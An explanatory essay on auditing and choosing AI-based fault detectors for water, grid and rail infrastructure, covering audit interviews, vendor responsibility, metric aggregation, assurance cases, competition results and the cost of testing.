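The reviewer interviews groups including leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and the people the system affects, and also examines data, models and test results so that the review does not depend only on what people say. For a leak detector, leaders might have to explain why they chose a model and which inspections it replaces. Developers could show how they split the data and which leaks the model misses. Deployers might show who receives the alarms, what happens at shift changes and how they would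 notice drift. At Marshall, interviews with the analyst and the operator would probably have revealed that each thought the other was responsible for identifying a leak.

Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a housing allocation tool at a public agency, and interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the prototype is usable in different organisations and finds problems specific to each system. They also found that reviewers need flexibility and that the timing of a review matters.

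The evidence for using it on infrastructure is limited, because the research team carried out both trials itself and neither system monitored a physical asset. A reviewer would also need to know the plant, since a general AI specialist might not ask what happens to a leak alarm when the flow stops.

### Vendor secrecy and divided responsibility

Vendors often keep their models secret to protect their investment, which makes several of these checks harder. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that outside reviewers may lack access to important data. An owner can still log all of the model's inputs and outputs. To allow reconstruction, the vendor can supply a sealed copy of each version that the owner can run but not open, or deposit it with an independent third party.

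With a sealed copy, the owner can tell whether a missed leak came from a changed threshold or a changed model, but not why the model gave a low score or which other leaks it would miss for the same reason. The owner can partly investigate these questions by feeding the model altered readings, or an outside expert can examine it under a confidentiality agreement. Remote updates are a more basic problem because an owner who does not know which version was running cannot reconstruct what happened, so the contract should forbid updates without notice.

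Responsibility is also harder to settle when several companies are involved. After a missed fault, the vendor may blame the sensors or the threshold, while the operator blames the model. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a vendor's AI assistant gives a grid operator unsafe advice, and the response is hampered partly because it is unclear who is responsible. Their review concerns large general-purpose models, but the same problem could arise with a simple leak detector, which can involve a vendor, an installer, a sensor supplier and a utility.

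The companies involved can agree on their responsibilities in advance, although courts may eventually decide who pays for a failure. The asset owner should usually set the alarm threshold because it knows the consequences of missed problems and false alarms. The vendor should be responsible for the model's performance within the stated limits and for telling customers about faults that other users find. Whoever maintains the sensors should be responsible for their readings.

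Naming an accountable person can also create a scapegoat. An operator who gets 45 alarms an hour and has no information about the model's limits is easy to blame for ignoring the one that mattered. Workload records can help prevent this by showing what the operator was facing at the time. At Marshall, the NTSB identified mistakes by individual staff, but it also found that "pervasive organizational failures", including inadequate control room training, made the rupture and prolonged release possible.

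### Whether good records make an asset safer

Critics can reasonably object that records are evidence of diligence rather than safety. Before the rupture at Marshall, Enbridge had written procedures, qualified operators, leak detection software and a ten-minute rule based on an earlier accident. According to the NTSB, managers were confident that the rule would limit the consequences of any leak. The rule may have made the company less safe by reassuring managers while the control room ignored it. Canada's National Energy Board also found that staff had not followed approved procedures.

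Kim and colleagues say that process and results each give incomplete information about a system's quality. They do not claim that a good process causes good results, and say that establishing this would take long-term studies across many fields.

The objection is stronger against records of activity, such as a training certificate or a signed procedure, than against records of results, such as the share of planted leaks that the night shift isolated within an hour. Marshall had plenty of activity records. A monthly count of restarts that broke the ten-minute limit would have been a record of results, and managers could have compared it with what they believed.

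Even results can mislead if staff know which ones managers track. Staff may close alarms quickly to improve response times without finding the cause, and incident reports may fall only because people have stopped reporting. Unannounced exercises and random field checks are harder to manipulate, so they deserve more weight than the control room's figures on its own performance.

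## Combining the measurements into a deployment decision

After testing, an owner may have detection rates for several kinds of fault, a false alarm rate, stress-test results and a log of control-room exercises. A single model rarely does best on all of these, and the owner still has to decide whether to deploy a model and for what use.

### Four ways to combine the same results

Suppose a water company is choosing between three leak detectors. The table gives made-up detection rates.

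| Detector | Ordinary conditions | One sensor failed | Frost | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

A weighted sum multiplies each result by a weight and adds the products. With equal weights, A and B tie, although A misses four in five leaks during frost. A's good results elsewhere offset those misses in the total, but they do not help customers whose mains burst during frost.

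Setting a minimum score for each property avoids this problem. A minimum of 0.50 rejects A and passes B and C. But it doesn't help choose between B and C, and a score of 0.49 fails while a nearly identical 0.51 passes.

Another method discards any option that some other option beats on every property, leaving the non-dominated set. B beats C in all three conditions, so only A and B remain. The company does not have to choose weights, but the method can leave too many options. If ten detectors had unrelated random scores, about three would remain after a comparison on two properties and about seven after a comparison on four. A detector that never raises an alarm would usually remain, because no other detector can have a lower false alarm rate.

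An assurance case is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian et al., 2024) cites an international standard that describes it as a "reasoned, auditable artefact" and requires it to set out the claim, argument, evidence and assumptions. Unlike the other methods, an assurance case can express a conclusion such as "A is acceptable if crews survey the pipes by hand during frost". But it takes the most work and relies most on the writer's judgement.

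Floors are harder to pass than they seem when tests are small. Even a detector with a true detection rate of 99% has only a 75% chance of passing the 29-out-of-29 test for a floor of 90%. If an owner sets five such floors and the results are independent, its chance of passing all five is only 23%. It is therefore better to reserve floors for failures that nothing else would catch, and to plan a larger test that allows a miss.

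### The power-grid simulation challenge

*Machine Learning for Physical Simulation Challenge Results and Retrospective Analysis* (Leyli-abadi, Picault and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 competition that scored entries with a weighted sum. The competition tested simulators used in grid operation, so it provides evidence about scoring methods but not about fault detection.

Grid operators need to know whether the loss of one power line would overload others. They run a physical solver for each possible loss, which can mean millions of simulations a day on a real grid. In one competition, entrants had to build a faster substitute for the solver on a model grid with 118 substations and 186 lines. They trained it on 300,000 simulated cases with at most one line disconnected.

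The organisers scored the entries with LIPS (Learning Industrial Physical Systems), a benchmarking framework, on four criteria:

- Prediction error for currents, power flows and voltages, on 100,000 new cases with one line disconnected.
- Compliance with eight physical laws. One is that the power entering a substation must equal the power leaving it.
- Performance on unseen grid layouts, which repeated both measurements on 200,000 cases with two nearby lines disconnected.
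- Speed compared with a fast physical solver.

Let E be the score for prediction error, L the score for physical laws and S the score for speed, with 1 for one disconnected line and 2 for two. The total was:

score = 0.3 × (0.66 E₁ + 0.34 L₁) + 0.3 × (0.66 E₂ + 0.34 L₂) + 0.4 S

Each error or physical-law measurement earned two points if it was "great", one if it was "acceptable" and none otherwise. For currents, an error below 2% was great and one above 5% was unacceptable. The table shows the leading entries' scores as percentages of the maximum. The scores for physical laws were the same with one disconnected line as with two.

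| Entry | Error, one line | Error, two lines | Physical laws | Speed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Arizona State University | 100% | 100% | 81% | 17% | 62.88 |
| Xi'an Jiaotong University | 100% | 83% | 50% | 29% | 57.96 |
| MPData (removed) | 0% | 0% | 38% | 100% | 47.65 |
| University of Toronto | 67% | 33% | 31% | 39% | 41.79 |

The third-highest total went to an entry that scored zero for prediction error. Speed alone was worth 40 points, and the minimum for a prize was 37.6, the score of the better of the organisers' two baseline models. The organisers removed this entry and another like it by hand. If they had given speed a weight of 50% and reduced the other weights in proportion, this entry would have come first. Requiring a minimum score for prediction error would have excluded it automatically.

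Ranking the entries only by prediction error with one line disconnected would have produced the same three prizewinners, but the two leading universities would have tied for first, ahead of Toronto. The scoring bands do not show which of the two had the smaller errors. The fourth-place entry earned only 17% for prediction error and would have fallen behind two others that earned 50%. The main benefit of the extra criteria was to separate the two leaders, because Arizona State did better on unseen layouts and physical laws.

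The competition aimed to make simulations at least ten times faster. Enforcing that aim as a floor would also have eliminated the two most accurate entries, from Arizona State and Xi'an Jiaotong. Over ten final runs, they were on average 7.9 and 9.7 times faster than the solver, while Toronto's entry was 12.4 times faster.

The physical solver is the most useful comparison. It gives the reference answers, so it earned full marks for everything except speed and scored 60.2, or 62.5 in a faster mode. Arizona State's winning entry averaged 64.2, Xi'an Jiaotong's 57.9 and Toronto's 41.2. By the organisers' weights, operators would do better to keep the solver than to adopt the second or third entry. The winning entry was itself largely a solver. It used a neural network to make a first guess at the voltage angles, then solved the physical equations numerically.

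### A contest without a winner

*The Battle of the Water Sensor Networks (BWSN)* (Ostfeld, Uber and colleagues, 2008) reports on an earlier contest between 15 designs for placing contamination sensors in two real water networks. The organisers compared the designs on four measures: the time to detection, the number of people affected before detection, the volume of contaminated water consumed, and the share of contamination events detected. They refused to add up the results into a single score. The table gives three of the measures for some of the five-sensor designs, tested on 37,152 simulated events in the smaller network.

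| Design | Average time to detection | People affected | Events detected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dorini and colleagues | 1,068 min | 258 | 80% |
| Propato and Piller | 711 min | 164 | 73% |
| Berry and colleagues | 542 min | 140 | 61% |
| Trachtman | 391 min | 142 | 24% |
| Gueli | 794 min | 403 | 70% |

Propato and Piller's design beats Gueli's on all four measures, so a water company can reject Gueli's whatever its priorities. None of the other four designs beats another on every measure. Ostfeld and colleagues therefore concluded that they could not declare a winner.

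Some of this conflict comes from the scoring. The averages for time and people affected include only detected events, so Trachtman's design looks fast partly because the 76% of events it missed are left out. The organisers excluded missed events from the time measure because small plumes at the edge of the network, which do little harm, would have dominated it. But they note that it would have been better to include missed events in the number of people affected. Leak detectors have the same problem, because missing the slowest leaks improves their average delay. A fairer average would include each missed leak, using the time it took someone else to find it.

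The contest also shows how a weighted sum can count one quality several times. Designs that detected contamination sooner also tended to reduce the number of people affected and the amount of contaminated water consumed. With four equal weights, early detection would in effect receive three quarters of the total. Ostfeld and colleagues suggest that future contests keep only one of the three related measures and compare it with the share of events detected.

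### Trade-offs, and properties that improve together

Li, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Trustworthy AI*, warn that improving each property separately does not guarantee a more trustworthy system. For example, training a model to resist adversarial inputs can lower its ordinary accuracy, and protecting private data can limit how fully someone can explain an output. But properties can also support each other, and the paper cites research in which models that resisted small changes in their inputs also did better on new data.

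*Study Design and Demystification of Physics Informed Neural Networks* (Leyli-abadi, Marot and Picault, 2025) measured both effects on two small simulated grids. The study started with a plain neural network that predicts voltage angles. One variant added a training penalty for predictions that broke the law that power flows must balance at each substation. A hybrid used a neural network to make a first guess, then repeatedly refined that guess using the physical equations.

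| Grid | Model | Average error | Law violations | Speed-up |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 substations | Plain network | 0.01 | 40% | 4 |
| 14 substations | With penalty | 0.06 | 35% | 4 |
| 14 substations | Hybrid | 0.002 | 1% | 2 |
| 36 substations | Plain network | 0.1 | 50% | 8 |
| 36 substations | With penalty | 0.7 | 45% | 8 |
| 36 substations | Hybrid | 0.04 | 20% | 4 |

The penalty reduced violations by five percentage points but made the average error six or seven times as large. The hybrid reduced both but was half as fast. The study concludes that models with physical knowledge did better on most criteria, which is true of the hybrid but not of the penalty.

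A trade-off between two properties may therefore be specific to one design. If a vendor says that a more robust model has to be less accurate, the owner should ask which other designs the vendor tried. The trade-off also matters less if the owner doesn't need the property that gets worse. Halving the speed would hurt a grid operator running millions of simulations, but Yan's bridge detector could be far slower without harm.

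### A short assurance case for a water plant

Schnitzer and colleagues build an assurance case by listing what could go wrong with the AI, dividing each concern into goals, and giving each goal a requirement that someone can judge as met or not met. An assurance case can include floors. Their robustness requirement, for example, sets a separate minimum for each listed operating condition.

Suppose a treatment plant wants a detector for faulty or falsified tank level readings. The plant also has independent float switches that stop the pumps when a tank is nearly full. Its engineers make the following claim:

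*At flows between 50% and 100% of capacity, the detector alerts the control room within ten minutes to at least 90% of false level readings that could cause an overflow. It raises fewer than one false alarm a week, and the float switches remain in service.*

The table gives the supporting argument, with made-up results.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds false readings | It detected 29 of 29 planted faults within ten minutes | Engineers chose the faults, and an attacker may think of others |
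| False alarms are rare | There were none in three weeks of normal operation | All three weeks were in summer |
| It tolerates a failed sensor | Simulated detection stayed above 90% with any one gauge frozen | Nobody tested two frozen gauges |
| Operators know when flow is out of range | A warning appeared in all 20 tests at low flow | The flow meter could fail |
| Operators respond correctly | They did so in 12 of 14 unannounced exercises | The true rate could be as low as 61% |
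| A missed fault does not cause an overflow | The float switches stopped the pumps in every yearly test | Someone on site could disable the switches |

The evidence supports using the detector as an additional alarm but not removing the float switches. On cautious estimates, the detector finds 90% of false readings and operators respond correctly to 61% of its alarms, so the plant can rely on them to deal with only about 55% of these faults.

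Each doubt in the last column should also lead to an action or a restriction, so that known problems are not ignored. The engineers could approve the detector until October and count false alarms through the winter before renewing the approval. They could also ask a security specialist who has not seen the planted faults to design new ones.

### A real case from the railways

*Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes an example safety case from safe.trAIn, a German research project on a driverless regional train. The train's AI detects obstacles on the track, a task closer to image-based monitoring than to vibration analysis. When *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) was published, there were no approved standards for certifying such trains, so the project had to work out what evidence an assessor would need.

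The project listed 22 concerns, including wrong labels in the training data, poor robustness and an incomplete description of the operating range. It identified ways to address 17 of them, such as robustness tests, expert reviews and trial runs in which the AI has no control over the train. Four remained open:

- The project could not show that results from synthetic images would hold for real ones.
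- It lacked sufficient methods to find unusual situations within the operating range and show that the model handles them.
- It did not study whether the model's uncertainty was under control.
- It did not apply existing methods for detecting data drift to the train.

The project judged that the last concern, concept drift, was irrelevant because obstacles such as people will not change much during a train's lifetime. This assumption is reasonable for people but less certain for vehicles and other objects on the line.

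The four open concerns include the situations in which an obstacle detector is most likely to fail. An average over all 22 concerns would hide this, since the project had suitable methods for 77% of them. The safety case is more useful because an assessor can see these gaps and refuse approval, or allow the train to run only with a driver on board.

For the same train's track detector, Schnitzer and colleagues leave out attacks with manipulated images because the project's risk analysis rated them as very unlikely, an argument a water plant could not use. They also give all their numerical thresholds as symbols, without values, and warn that fixed limits can give false confidence when nobody knows how one component's score affects the safety of the whole system. They propose a joint judgement by safety, AI and railway experts, which is sensible but hard for an outsider to check.

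### Could one expected-cost figure replace all this?

A critic could say that owners need only one number, the expected cost of using each model under realistic conditions:

yearly cost = Σ over conditions [missed faults × cost of a miss + false alarms × cost of a false alarm]

Robustness would be covered because the conditions include frost and failed sensors, and a useful explanation would show up as a lower repair cost. The cost-weighted alarm threshold discussed earlier works the same way.

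The three leak detectors show the strength of this argument. Suppose 90% of leaks occur in ordinary conditions, 5% during a sensor failure and 5% in frost. Detector A would then detect 91% of leaks and B only 74%. If their false alarms cost the same, the floor of 0.50 rejected A, the better detector.

But frost also bursts pipes. If 60% of leaks occur in frost and 5% while a sensor has failed, A detects 50% of leaks and B detects 69%. If the share during sensor failures stays at 5%, A is better only when less than about 31% of leaks occur in frost. A company with years of repair records roughly knows the share that occurs in frost, but one with a new network may not.

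The critic is right if the owner knows the conditions and the costs, which is most likely when:

- similar faults are common enough to count, and future conditions will resemble past ones;
- most of the losses are financial and fall on the owner;
- the worst plausible loss is one the owner could bear;
- nobody is trying to defeat the model.

Small leaks in a large network and worn bearings in a fleet of spare pumps often meet these conditions. In *Battle of the Leakage Detection and Isolation Methods* (Vrachimis, Eliades and colleagues, 2022), 18 teams searched for leaks in a simulated town, and the organisers judged them on economic criteria. The aim was to reduce both the water lost and the staff time spent locating leaks. A leak of 5% of the town's average inflow loses about 6,500 cubic metres a month, so finding it a month earlier saves about £6,500 at £1 per cubic metre.

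Even in this contest, the costs were incomplete. Vrachimis and colleagues counted the value of lost water but not faster pipe deterioration or damage to other people's property. They also left out sensor errors and the new bursts that repairs can cause. They knew the time, size and place of every leak only because they had simulated the town.

An owner can sometimes choose between models using only rough cost estimates. Suppose one model misses 5% of faults and raises 100 false alarms a year, while another misses 20% and raises 10. If a false alarm costs £1,000 and one fault occurs each year, the first model is cheaper whenever a miss costs more than £600,000. An owner who puts the cost of a miss between £1 million and £5 million can therefore choose the first. If the estimate runs from £100,000 to £5 million, either model could be cheaper.

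The single figure is least reliable for bridge collapses and attacks. Collapses are too rare for an owner to estimate their frequency from its own records. An attacker who knows that detector A fails in frost will wait for frost, so the share of faults in each condition depends on which detector the company buys. The separation theorem also shows that two models with identical test results, and so identical calculated costs, can perform differently later.

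An average also treats very different risks as equal. Losing £10,000 every year has the same expected cost as a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing £10 million, but the second loss could bankrupt a small utility or involve deaths. Ostfeld and colleagues recommend considering risk as well as expected values when placing contamination sensors. An owner can give catastrophic losses extra weight, but the result then depends largely on how much weight they choose.

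A practical compromise is to set minimum performance requirements for detecting failures that could kill people or that the owner could not recover from, then choose the model with the lowest expected cost among those that pass. The separate measurements are necessary either way, because calculating expected cost also requires detection and false alarm rates for each condition.

### What testing costs

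Testing every condition thoroughly is often impossible because, as Schnitzer and colleagues note, a cautious approach can require an impractically large number of test samples. They list six kinds of disturbance for the train's track detector, including sensor noise, bad weather and partly hidden track. Testing each of them 29 times takes 174 trials, which would cost £87,000 at £500 a trial. Testing every combination of their presence and absence 29 times takes 1,856 trials, which would cost £928,000.

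The owner can reduce this cost by testing only the combinations that seem dangerous on physical grounds, such as frost with a failed temperature sensor. Vendors can run general tests once for all their customers, so each owner need only test what is specific to its site. A test is worth paying for only if some possible result would change the decision. For example, a six-month validation programme would waste money if the company would install a cheap extra alarm on a spare pump whatever the outcome.

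That principle also helps prevent box-ticking. Assurance cases can become so long that nobody reads them critically. Zeller and Schnitzer cite one for a pedestrian detector that was huge even though the detector had a very restricted operating range, and they say it was still unclear whether the argument was complete. Before each test, the owner should therefore write down which result would stop or restrict deployment. If nobody can name such a result, the test probably makes the assurance case longer without making the system safer.

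### Comparing the model with present inspection

Delaying deployment also does harm if the model would find faults that inspectors now miss. Suppose a water company has 40 serious leaks a year, and its surveys find 60% of them in time. A new detector would find 85% in time, but the company requires at least 90%. If the company keeps the surveys because of that requirement, it will find ten fewer leaks in time each year than if it replaced them with the detector.

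The company can use the detector alongside the surveys. If the two methods miss leaks independently, together they would find 94% of leaks in time, about 14 more a year than the surveys alone. Even if false alarms and overconfidence cut the surveys' detection rate from 60% to 30%, the combined rate would be about 90%. The 90% floor is a sensible condition for cancelling the surveys, but not for adding the detector to them.

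An average can also make a model look like a safe replacement when it is not. The table gives made-up detection rates for a steel bridge where corrosion and fatigue cracks are equally common. The last row assumes that the inspectors and the model miss faults independently.

| Method | Corrosion | Fatigue cracks | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inspectors | 95% | 20% | 57.5% |
| Model | 30% | 90% | 60% |
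| Both | 96.5% | 92% | 94% |

The model has the better average, but an owner who relied on it alone would miss most of the corrosion that inspectors now find. A model should replace an inspection only if it is at least as good at detecting every serious type of fault that the inspection finds. Otherwise the owner should keep the part of the inspection that finds the faults the model detects less well, such as a yearly corrosion check.

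This comparison requires detection rates for the inspectors, which many owners have never measured. In a fair trial, the inspectors and the model are tested on the same planted or confirmed faults without being given the locations. If the inspectors find 12 of 20 and the model finds 15, the difference could easily be chance, and the owner should keep using both until they have been tested on more faults.
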